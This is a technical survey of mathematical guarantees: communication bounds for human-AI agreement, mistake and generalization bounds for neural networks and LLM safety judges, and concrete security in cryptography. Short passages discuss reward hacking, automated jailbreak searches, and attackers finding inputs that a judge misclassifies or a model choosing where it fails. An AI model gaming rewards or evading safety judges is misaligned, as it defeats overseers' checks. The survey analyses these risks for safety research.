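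Later results depend on what the agents announce. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), agents who tell each other only which action they favour can agree in a number of rounds of order 1/(εδ). *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that a protocol of this kind can need arbitrarily many bits in a game where little communication is enough.

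None of these bounds guarantees that the agents' answers are accurate. For example, if Alice and Bob both ignored their evidence and answered 0.5, they would agree without exchanging a message.

### Many agents and many objectives

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the framework to N agents, both human and artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or honesty. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of up to D states, which might be all the prompts and contexts an AI system could encounter. The agents agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expectations of the objective's value differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The agents need not share a prior, since an AI system can't be expected to start with the same prior as every person it works with.

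Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term bounds the number of messages needed to find a common prior. Each of the N agents can learn to distinguish at most D states, so the process takes up to N·D steps in total. Each step may take about N messages if the agents are connected in a ring and information has to pass around it. Repeating this for M objectives gives M·N²·D.

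The second term extends Aaronson's bound. Communication among N agents in a ring contributes N³. For all pairs to agree at once, each pair's failure probability has to be about N² times smaller, and the term divides by the square of that probability, which contributes N⁴. Dividing the failure probability among the M objectives contributes M² in the same way, and handling the objectives one at a time contributes another factor of M, for M³ in total.

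Aaronson's own bound for N agents has δε² in the denominator instead of δ²ε². With his version, the second term would be M²·N⁵/(δε²). The table gives values for both versions, calculated from the formulas with the unspecified constants set to 1. These values are not in the papers.

| | Small case | Large case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, objectives, states | 2, 1, 1,000 | 1,000, 100, 2^100 |
| ε and δ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
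| Finding a common prior | 4,000 messages | 1.3·10^38 messages |
| Agreeing, as Nayebi states it | 1.3 million messages | 10^35 messages |
| Agreeing, with Aaronson's δε² | 32,000 messages | 10^25 messages |
| Nayebi's lower bound | about 2 bits | 280 million bits |

A state in the large case takes only 100 bits to describe, about 12 characters of text.

The theorem as stated needs another assumption. Suppose there are two states, and the objective is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Alice's prior gives the second state a probability of 30 percent, Rob's gives it 70 percent, and neither has any evidence. In Nayebi's framework a message depends only on what its sender knows about the state, so their messages contain no information and their expectations stay 0.4 apart forever. Nayebi's proof relies on the idea that a lasting disagreement must eventually surprise one of them, but in this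 example neither has any reason to be surprised.

It would be enough to assume that the agents' combined evidence always identifies the state, but the agents could then agree with far less communication. Each agent can describe its evidence to a coordinator in 100 bits, and the coordinator can send back the state in another 100. For 1,000 agents and 100 objectives, this takes about 20 million bits, compared with 10^38 messages. The large figure in the table therefore applies to one protocol and does not show that agreement is difficult.

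### What a lower bound adds

An upper bound can be huge because the problem is hard, the protocol is wasteful, or the proof is loose. A lower bound shows that some overhead is unavoidable, no matter which protocol the agents use or how much computing power they have.

Nayebi's general lower bound is on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits. Its proof uses a hard case in which each agent holds a secret number and the objective is proportional to the sum of the numbers. With t bits, one agent can send another at most 2^t different messages, and each message brings the two within ε of each other for only a small share of the possible numbers. Adding up these shares gives a minimum of log₂((1−δ)/(2ε)) bits per pair, or 5.6 bits for ε = δ = 0.01. Multiplying by the 499,500 pairs and the 100 objectives gives the table's 280 million bits.

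The factor N² doesn't follow from this example, because one message can serve many pairs. Each agent could send the first six bits of its number to a coordinator, who would add them up and send each agent the 16-bit total. That brings all pairs within 0.01 and takes about 22,000 bits per objective, whereas the formula would require 2.8 million. The example supports a bit count that grows roughly in proportion to N, and a proof of N² would need a different example.

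The factor M is better supported, because if every objective concerns separate information, each new one requires more communication. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable and that designers should settle on a small set. But the lower bound grows only in proportion to M, so it becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical. For 100 objectives, even the table's figure is just 35 megabytes. The proposition also shows only that hard objectives exist, and real human values could be easier to agree on.

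Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the version published at the AAAI conference, comes closer to the upper bound by restricting the protocols. If ν measures how far apart the priors are, the bound becomes

M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)),

again up to a constant. It applies to agents who first construct a common prior in a particular way, and whose messages change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor per bit. Nayebi considers this realistic because people and machines usually change their beliefs gradually. The restriction excludes plain statements of fact, though. "It isn't state 7" reduces the likelihood of that state to zero, and the coordinator's cheap method consists of such statements.

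The results so far assume agents with unlimited computing power. Aaronson found that agents who can only sample from their priors need time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶) to imitate ideal reasoners convincingly. Nayebi gives an upper bound of about 10^(10^13.28) calls to basic routines for two such agents with a common prior and one objective, even when they only have to agree within ε = 0.5 with probability 1 − δ = 0.5. The exponent grows with the cube of a bound on the number of messages, which is 18,432 here. Aaronson's formula for two agents gives 8 messages for the same ε and δ, which would reduce the number of calls to about 10^1557. Most of the exponent therefore comes from the looser message bound, although neither number of calls is feasible.

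Under a simpler lower bound, two agents whose priors differ only over a state with probability ν need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover the difference. For a one-in-a-billion hazard, that is about a billion samples, and better analysis of the samples would not reduce the number. The designer of a quantilizer faces the same difficulty when measuring the baseline harm. Nayebi concludes from the bound that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in unintended ways, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. That claim goes further than the proposition, which covers only agents that draw samples without directing the search. Nayebi recommends directing the search by testing the situations where failure would matter most.

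### A finite number that is hard to approximate

The formulas for quantilizers and agreement contain quantities that a designer can at least write down. The Littlestone dimension, which bounds a learner's mistakes, is finite for any finite class of hypotheses but can be very hard to compute. This is why Spelda and Stritecky doubt that anyone can predict how often a language model will respond unsafely.

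The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every possible run of answers fits some rule in the class. If there are 1,024 questions and each rule answers yes to exactly one of them, the dimension is 1, because a learner can keep answering no until its first mistake, which reveals the rule. Some other classes with 1,024 rules have a dimension of 10. The best possible learner makes at most as many mistakes as the dimension, and no learner can guarantee fewer.

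Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Littlestone's dimension can be calculated by a program that tries every tree, but this is slow. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the dimension to within a certain constant factor, even given a table of every rule's answer to every question. Their proof assumes the standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness.

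Spelda and Stritecky treat each possible response as a rule for which tokens (pieces of text) belong to it. The safe responses form the class, and the model makes a mistake when it misjudges whether a token belongs to the safest response. The model's mistake bound is at least the dimension of this class. The two are equal only for the best possible learner, which would have to calculate dimensions at every step. Real language models don't do this, so even the exact dimension would give only the best learner's mistake bound.

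Spelda and Stritecky also see an advantage for safety, because attackers can't approximate the dimension either. If the developer keeps the safe responses hidden, attackers may be unable to predict how to make a model produce a particular unsafe response. But attackers don't need to predict this, because automated searches already find text that makes models comply with harmful requests, as Spelda and Stritecky themselves report.

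Despite the hardness result, counting the rules gives a crude upper bound. A tree of depth d needs at least 2^d different rules, so a class of 2^20 rules, about a million, has a dimension of at most 20. Finding out whether the true value is 20 or only 10 is much harder. With 1,000 possible questions, a direct search for a tree of depth 20 tries 1,000 questions and two answers at each of the 20 levels, or about 10^66 combinations.

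## Generalization bounds for neural networks: how they came to give usable numbers

Counting the rules in a class limits a learner's mistakes, and a similar count limits how often a trained neural network will be wrong on new data. A *generalization bound* is a theorem of the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term,

which holds with high probability over the choice of training data. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. For decades these bounds were vacuous for networks of realistic size. Since 2017 researchers have brought some of them down to informative numbers, usually by changing the network that the theorem is about.

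### Why counting parameters fails

For a network chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by ε or more to exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. But training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every network that training might have chosen. If there are M of them, the probability that any of them breaks the bound is at most M·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives the complexity term

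√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network with 471,000 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there are about 2^15,000,000 possible networks, and the formula gives an upper bound of about 975 percent on the test error. Bringing the complexity term below 100 percent would take more than five million images.

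Classical theory replaces ln M with a quantity based on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that networks of a given architecture can label in every possible way. For this architecture the best known upper limit on the VC dimension is 26 million, which is too large to give a useful bound with 55,000 images. The true value may be lower, but the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy note that 72 units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous on these images.

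A useful bound must depend on which network the training found. The same researchers trained a network of this size on randomly labelled images, and it got 0.7 percent of the training images wrong but 50.8 percent of the test images. With the true labels, the figures were 0.1 and 1.8 percent. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of images and the training error must hold in both cases, so even with a better analysis of the architecture, it cannot certify an error much below 50 percent in either.

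### Paying by the bit

The calculation above gives every network an equal share of the failure probability δ. Suppose instead that a network with a description of L bits gets the share δ·2^(−L). As with the universal prior, these shares add up to at most δ, provided no description is the beginning of another. The complexity term becomes

√((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This is a compression bound. The number of parameters no longer appears, so a huge network can have a small complexity term if it has a short description. The code that turns descriptions into networks must be fixed before anyone sees the training data.

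PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea to networks with random weights. The researcher fixes a prior P over weights in advance. Training produces another distribution Q, and the system draws new weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(training error, test error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Both errors are averages over Q. KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy between Q and P, which is zero if training changes nothing. If Q is a single network with an L-bit description, KL(Q‖P) is at most L·ln 2, which again gives a compression bound. The kl on the left is the relative entropy between two coins whose chances of heads are the two errors. Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but looser bound, in which the test error exceeds the training error by at most the square root of half the right-hand side.

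In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana used PAC-Bayes to get informative bounds for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended the method to networks with far more parameters than training examples, trained to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After ordinary training, they ran another 200,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise the bound, adjusting each weight's average value and random variation. A weight that can vary widely without causing errors takes little information to specify. They also centred P on the network's random starting weights, so that only the changes made by training would count.

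For the network with 471,000 parameters, the relative entropy was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, compared with 15 million bits for the stored parameters. The resulting bound on the test error was 16.1 percent. The simpler square-root version of the bound would have given about 24.5 percent, so the sharper inequality accounts for a good part of the improvement. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 percent, while the measured errors were between 3.2 and 3.5 percent. With random labels, the relative entropy rose to about 201,000 nats and the bound was correctly vacuous.

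The guarantee covers only the randomised networks. The network from ordinary training made about half as many errors, but has no bound of its own.

### A worked example with 80 bits

A *judge* is a language model that classifies another model's answers, for example as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) trains adaptors for existing judges. An adaptor is a small set of numbers that modifies the judge's original weights. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the most compact adaptor has one number for each of 32 layers, and each number is −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. With 2 bits per number and 16 bits for the scale, this adaptor takes 80 bits to describe. The original weights add nothing to the total because they were fixed beforehand.

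One of their benchmarks, Egida, has 792 training examples built from attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. Marking the length of the code and recording which version of the adaptor they chose takes up to 17 more bits. With L = 97 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is

√((97·0.693 + 3.0) / (2·792)) ≈ 0.21.

The published bound implies a training error of about 18 percent, so this formula limits the test error to about 39 percent. The researchers' sharper inequality gives 38.2 percent. The judge was wrong on 14.3 percent of separate test examples.

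The table shows the complexity term for adaptors of three sizes, calculated with the same formula. The 576-bit adaptor stores a separate scale for each layer. The last row uses the shortest description of a standard adaptor (LoRA) on the largest benchmark, BeaverTails, which has 300,567 examples.

| Size of adaptor | Complexity term with 792 examples | Complexity term with 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
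| 80 bits | 21 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| 576 bits | 51 percentage points | 2.6 percentage points |
| 800,000 bits | about 1,870 percentage points | 96 percentage points |

On BeaverTails, Lamb and colleagues report error bounds of 16.9 to 22.6 percent for five judges with compact adaptors. The judges' measured error rates were 16.2 to 21.3 percent, so the bounds are tight. But those error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with standard adaptors, for which every bound was vacuous.

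Anyone who needs only a number can often get a better one by testing the network on data kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to a single network, so the bound has no complexity term. Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds of around 3 percent this way, far below the 16 to 22 percent they obtained without held-out data. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison, holding out about a tenth of the data was enough for the held-out test to give the tighter bound on the two smallest benchmarks. The compression bound lets developers train on every example, which matters when labelled data are scarce. It also helps explain why a network generalizes, whereas a held-out test only measures how well it does.

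Both methods require that the examples did not influence the parts treated as fixed. If a benchmark was in the original judge's training data, the true description is longer than 80 bits and the bound may be false. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but they did not train the original judges.

### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. Their usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next token, and it has no upper limit, but the bounds above require one. Successive tokens also depend on each other, so they are not independent examples.

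In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion parameters. The usual loss has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of random guessing, which keeps the loss at or below ln(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens. Because tokens within a document are not independent, they treated whole documents as the examples. But language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the researchers had to confine training to a small random set of directions in the space of possible weight changes. In a later paper, some of the same researchers wrote that the compression needed, by a factor of more than 100, severely harms a model's performance.

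*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) bounds a different quantity. It keeps the text before each token fixed and bounds the expected loss if only that token were drawn again. Every token then counts as a data point, which allows much longer descriptions of the model. But the guarantee covers only new continuations of the training texts, not entirely new documents.

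Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. Let C be the length of the model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. Apart from a negligible term, the expected loss of the compressed model is at most

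training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2C) is the cost of smoothing, and the last term is the cost of storing each weight in only a few bits.

The illustration uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per weight, so C is about 1/9. The four terms after the training loss add up to 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among 45. The main term contributes 1.2 nats here. The 2024 version of that term, which grows with √C instead of C, would contribute at least 2.6.

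Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the open Pythia models with 4 bits per weight, leaving out the largest model because rounding its weights failed. The bound improved as the models grew. But at a fixed number of bits per weight and tokens per parameter, C stays the same, so the bound's largest term does not shrink. They argued that larger models contain less information per parameter than the 4 bits counted here, but they gave no way to reconstruct a model from that smaller amount of information.

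*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a method. A student model proposes samples of text from its own distribution, and a teacher model picks which sample the student trains on next. The student's random proposals can be regenerated from a seed, so the description only needs to contain the teacher's choices. These take few bits when the two models' distributions are nearly the same. Anyone with the list of choices can repeat the training and recover the student.

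Descriptions of this kind take close to 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In the formula above, going from 3 bits to 1 reduces the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues report tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding didn't make the model worse. The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher. The researchers calculate the description's length without writing the description out, since writing it out would require choosing the samples in full-size batches, which would take exponential time.

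In their experiments, the number of bits per parameter falls as models grow. If that trend continued indefinitely, the gap between training and test loss would shrink to zero. The bound for each model they measured is a finite guarantee, but the prediction that the gap reaches zero is extrapolated from a fitted curve.

### Bounds for reasoning models and prompts

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the accuracy of a model trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model samples its answers at random, so its score on a prompt varies between attempts. They treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the data, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, those numbers and the model.

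A standard adaptor again gave a vacuous bound. The researchers therefore trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, trained a student with a tiny adaptor to imitate it, and rounded each of the adaptor's numbers to one of five values. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. In four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy but above the original 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

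More computation would reduce part of that gap. Zhu and colleagues had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training prompts per domain, but estimated the student's accuracy from 4,096 of them. Their formula adds 2.2 percentage points to allow for this smaller sample.

The learned part of a system can also be a prompt. If all prompts are equally likely, a 50-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 780 bits to specify. With 100 examples, the complexity term is then about 165 percent, too large for the bound to be informative. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains informative bounds by using a prior that carries more information about which prompts are likely to work.

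### What a low average error leaves open

All these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Lamb and colleagues' certificate no longer applies if the developer changes the model being judged, its system prompt or the mix of requests it receives. A labelled sample from the new source can restore a guarantee. If nobody used that sample to choose the network, the new bound needs no complexity term, as in an ordinary held-out test.

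An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. The Egida examples include attacks, so the bound covers further attacks drawn in the same way, but not a search for inputs that this particular judge misclassifies. A judge with an error rate of 14.3 percent misclassifies about one example in seven, and an attacker who finds a harmful answer that the judge accepts can reuse it. The bound also does not protect against a model that can choose where it fails, which is the problem that arose for debate.

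Rare disasters are a problem even without an attacker, because the error rate counts a disaster the same as any other error. If the judge with the 80-bit adaptor had made no errors on the 300,567 BeaverTails examples, Lamb and colleagues' formula would limit its error rate to about one in 3,900. That would still allow about 80,000 errors over 315 million decisions. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AISI's research agenda, asks for bounds that relate an adversary's power to the severity of the harm, which an average error rate cannot do.

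### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory takes a different approach to the same question. In a neural network, many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour, which violates an assumption of classical statistics. Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner that averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Under certain conditions, its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by

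λ/n + (terms that shrink faster than 1/n).

The number λ is the *learning coefficient*. In classical models it is half the number of parameters. If that held for Dziugaite and Roy's smaller network, λ would be about 235,000 and λ/n would be 4.3 nats, well above the loss from guessing randomly between two labels, which is 0.69 nats. In neural networks, λ can be much smaller than half the number of parameters.

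The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the set of weights with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε falls. Suppose a model has one weight w and its excess loss is w². The set is then an interval whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The second interval is wider when ε is small, so specifying a weight inside it takes less information. This resembles the PAC-Bayes idea that weights with room to vary need fewer bits.

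The formula is still a limit guarantee, since it does not bound the omitted terms for any particular n. Suppose the excess loss is w⁴ + 10^(−6)·w². When w is very close to zero, the second term is larger, so λ is 1/2. But this only matters for excess losses below about 10^(−12), which a learner reaches after about 10^12 examples. Before that, the learner behaves much as if λ were 1/4. For any likely amount of data, the correct λ would therefore overestimate the excess loss by about a factor of two.

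Evidence from real networks is so far mostly about measuring λ. Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate a local version of it around a network's trained weights. Their estimates were close for deep linear networks, whose exact values are known. This supports the estimator but does not test whether the error of an ordinary trained network follows λ/n. Such a network usually uses a single setting of the weights found by gradient descent, not a Bayesian average. AISI lists as an open problem whether local learning coefficients measured during training can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

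## Cryptography: from asymptotic to concrete security

Cryptographers got informative bounds in the 1990s by changing the form of their theorems, whereas deep learning theorists got them mostly by changing the network. The older definition of security gave a guarantee only in the limit, so it didn't help engineers choose a key length. The newer theorems give a numerical bound for each key length, although the bound is sometimes useless and cryptographers still disagree about what it means.

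### Secure once the key is long enough

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced formal definitions of secure encryption in the early 1980s. In the tradition they founded, a scheme with k-bit keys is *asymptotically secure* if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in k has only a negligible chance of success. "Negligible" means that for every power c, the chance is below 1/k^c once k is large enough.

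This definition sets no requirement at any particular k. If a designer alters a secure scheme so that it sends messages unencrypted whenever the key is shorter than a million bits, the scheme is still asymptotically secure, just as a logical inductor can start with any amount of nonsense. The definition also doesn't rule out attacks whose running time grows exponentially but slowly, such as one that takes 2^(k/100) steps and breaks a 3,072-bit key in about two seconds on an ordinary computer.

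Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, gives the asymptotic form of security theorems as one reason why the theory had so little influence on the protocols people used. Practitioners need to know how much computation a scheme withstands and how long its keys must be. Theorists could answer that the numbers were in their proofs, but Bellare thought this attitude hid the importance of improving the numbers.

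### Attackers with a budget

Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway developed the alternative, *concrete security*, in the mid-1990s. It starts from a game with a definite winner. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) describes one version, in which an attacker submits pairs of equally long messages. A machine with a secret key encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right one, and the attacker has to work out which. The attacker's *advantage* is the probability that it answers "right" when the right messages were encrypted, minus the probability that it answers "right" when the left messages were encrypted. An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of zero.

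A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if no attacker that takes at most t steps and makes at most q queries has an advantage above ε. Here t, q and ε are specific numbers, and the definition doesn't require the security parameter k to grow.

For example, a message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that lets the receiver detect forged messages. The CBC MAC builds one from a block cipher, which scrambles blocks of l bits under a secret key. Bellare's version of the theorem limits the chance of forging a tag, after seeing q tagged messages of up to n blocks each, to

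ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l,

where ε is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function with similar resources. With a million messages of 1,000 blocks, the second term is 16 percent for the old cipher DES, whose blocks have 64 bits. For AES, its successor with 128-bit blocks, it is about 10^(−20).

The best attack Bellare cites needs about 2^(l/2) messages, or 4.3 billion for DES. For messages of a few blocks, the theorem becomes vacuous at nearly the same number, so the proof and the attack together give a close estimate of the scheme's security. For messages of 1,000 blocks, the theorem becomes vacuous after 2.5 million messages, about 1,700 times fewer than the attack needs.

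Nobody can prove a value of ε for AES, so the usual argument starts from a conjecture, as Bernstein and Lange (2013) explain in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*. After years of failing to find better attacks, cryptographers conjecture that an attacker with 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 blocks has an advantage of at most 2^(−21) against AES. The theorem then implies an advantage of less than 2^(−20) against the CBC MAC. Cryptographers could conjecture the CBC MAC bound directly, but hundreds of protocols use AES, and experts don't have time to attack each one as thoroughly as they have attacked AES.

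Concrete security statements are longer than asymptotic ones. When the attacker can also have messages decrypted, the advantage depends on six quantities: the key length, the running time, and the number and total length of both encryption and decryption queries.

### Reductions and the factor of 2^40

The proofs are reductions. A reduction takes any program that breaks the protocol and uses it to build one that solves a problem everyone believes is hard, such as inverting the RSA function. So nobody can break the protocol unless they can also solve that problem.

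The wrapper usually takes longer, or succeeds less often, than the program inside it. If the attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the wrapper takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, the *tightness gap* is

(T′·ε)/(T·ε′).

A reduction is tight if this ratio is small. Suppose instead that the ratio is 2^40, that both programs succeed with the same probability, and that the hard problem takes at least 2^128 steps. Then T′ = 2^40·T, so T is at least 2^128/2^40 = 2^88. The scheme is nominally 128-bit, but the proof guarantees only 88 bits of security. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^128 steps would take about 10 trillion years, and 2^88 steps would take about 10 years.

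Losses of this size occur in simple schemes such as Full Domain Hash, in which a signer hashes a message and applies the inverse of the RSA function to the result. To invert RSA at a given point, Bellare and Rogaway's reduction presents that point to the attacker as the hash of one message, and it succeeds only if the attacker forges a signature on that message. The loss is about the number of hashes the attacker computes, which could be 2^60. Jean-Sébastien Coron reduced it to about the number of signatures the attacker sees. If that number is 2^40, the guarantee rises from 68 bits to 88 without any change to the scheme.

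A designer who wants the full 128 bits of security can start from a problem that takes 2^168 steps. For elliptic curves, where the best practical attack takes about the square root of the group's size, this means 336-bit keys instead of 256-bit ones. But standards bodies generally ignore tightness gaps when they recommend key sizes, according to *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019).

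Many of these gaps may be harmless artefacts of the proof, but some correspond to real attacks. Koblitz and Menezes describe schemes with single-user security proofs that become n times easier to attack when there are n users and the attacker needs to break only one. MQDSS, a signature scheme submitted to the US standards agency NIST, had an asymptotic proof and a claimed security level of 128 bits. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha found a way to forge its signatures in 2^95 operations, without contradicting the asymptotic proof.

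### What designers gained

Concrete bounds can rank schemes that an asymptotic theorem treats as equally good. Bellare and colleagues liken caring only whether a reduction is polynomial to caring only whether a problem has a polynomial algorithm, without asking which algorithm is fastest. They rank counter mode, one way of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, above the more common CBC mode. The attacker's advantage is at most 2ε for counter mode, while the bound for CBC adds a term of about b²/2^l after b blocks of l bits. With DES, this term reaches 100 percent after about 34 gigabytes.

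The ranking depends on a modelling choice. The counter-mode bound treats the cipher as a random function, and the CBC bound treats it as a random permutation, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. Real block ciphers are permutations, and the standard correction adds about b²/2^l to the counter-mode bound as well. Both bounds are explicit enough for readers to check how this choice affects the ranking.

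Proofs also changed which schemes people used. Bellare and Rogaway designed OAEP, a way of formatting messages before RSA encryption, and gave a proof that it resists attackers who can have other messages decrypted. The proof treats the hash function as truly random. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher used such an attack to break the message format in a widely used standard, and the company RSA adopted OAEP. Bellare points out that Bleichenbacher's attack fails against OAEP even though OAEP's designers had never thought of that attack. Victor Shoup later found a gap in the proof, which other researchers closed for RSA with a looser reduction.

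### A guarantee against attackers with negative time

The Blum–Blum–Shub generator produces random-looking bits. It repeatedly squares a secret number modulo N, a large product of two primes, and outputs the last few bits of each result. If factoring N is hard, nobody should be able to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. An asymptotic theorem shows that on the order of log log N bits per squaring are safe. For a 768-bit N, log₂ log₂ N is about 9.6, so some authors concluded that 9 bits were safe.

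The theorem doesn't support this, because "on the order of" hides a constant. Koblitz and Menezes put the 768-bit modulus and 9 bits into the best available concrete theorems. One theorem guarantees security against attackers whose running time is at most a huge negative number. This limit is the time needed to factor N, divided by the loss in the reduction, minus the reduction's own overhead, and it is negative because the overhead is larger than the quotient. The other theorem gives a limit of 2 to a large negative power, which is far less than one step, so both theorems are true but vacuous.

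*A Survey of Results on the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Number Generator* reports what a later analysis recommends for 2^20 outputs and an attacker with 2^100 clock cycles: a 6,800-bit modulus and 5 bits per squaring. With ordinary multiplication, that takes about 140 times as much work per bit as the 768-bit version. (The survey's formula gives a negative limit for these values too, and would need about 9,200 bits, so either the formula or the recommendation probably contains a misprint.)

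Lattice-based encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, has a more famous proof with a larger gap. Oded Regev showed that breaking a typical instance of its underlying problem is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as solving the hardest instances of another lattice problem. Koblitz and Menezes report that for one reasonable choice of parameters the factor is 2^504. NIST nevertheless standardised a lattice-based scheme in 2024. Its designers chose the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

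### Attacks that exist but nobody can find

A concrete definition covers every attack program within the budget, including programs that nobody could write. Bernstein and Lange argue that counting these programs makes the standard conjectures about AES and other systems false.

Their attack on AES with 128-bit keys uses a method that Martin Hellman published in 1980. A chain starts from some key. Encrypting a fixed block under that key gives the next key, and this repeats for about 2^43 steps. Only the start and end of the chain are stored. A table of 2^43 such chains covers about 2^86 keys, and about 2^43 tables cover a large share of all keys. Given the same block encrypted under an unknown key, the attacker continues the chain from there until it reaches a stored end, then recomputes that chain from its start to recover the key. This takes about 2^85 steps over all the tables, far fewer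 than the 2^128 needed to try every key.

Building the tables takes about 2^128 steps, as many as trying every key, so AES users are in no danger. But the definition counts only the size and running time of the finished program, not the work needed to find it. By that definition, AES has about 85 bits of security. The elliptic curve P-256 has about 86, after a precomputation of 2^170 steps, and RSA with 3,072-bit keys has just under 125. The discrepancy differs from system to system, so no single correction fixes all the conjectures.

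The figures also depend on the machine model. The usual model counts a table lookup as one step, however large the table is. On a real chip, a larger table takes up more area and signals take longer to cross it. If attacks are measured by chip area multiplied by time, precomputation no longer helps much, and the figures for both AES and P-256 return to about 2^128. Bernstein and Lange recommend this measure, together with a requirement that the attack be constructible. They expect most existing proofs to hold under these changes, but with different numbers.

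Asymptotic definitions can avoid the problem by requiring one program that works for all key lengths, which rules out tables made for one cipher. Bernstein and Lange reject that remedy because AES is a single function with a fixed block length, so a definition about growing keys doesn't apply to it.

The same issue caused a public dispute over HMAC, a widely used MAC built from a hash function. In 2006 Bellare proved a theorem about a close relative of HMAC. He assumed that guessing the key was the best attack on the hash function's inner component, and concluded that with SHA-1 the scheme was secure for up to about 2^60 queries on messages of up to 2^20 blocks. Koblitz and Menezes objected that his reduction relied on a pair of messages that exists but that nobody can find. The assumption therefore had to hold even against attacks that nobody can find, and simple attacks of this kind do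 better than guessing the key. On their calculation, the guarantee covers at most 2^30 queries.

Bellare replied that concrete security is inherently about all programs, whether or not anyone can find them, and that experts had understood this from the start. Bellare and Goldwasser had also argued in lecture notes that a proof is better if it covers attacks nobody can find, because it rules out more attackers. Koblitz and Menezes answer that such a proof also needs a stronger assumption, which nobody can test because cryptanalysts look only for attacks they can carry out. Bellare was right about the theorem, and his critics found no false step in it. Their objection to the figure of 2^60 was also right, because the figure came from combining a theorem about all attacks with an estimate based only on known ones.

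### How far the comparison with alignment goes

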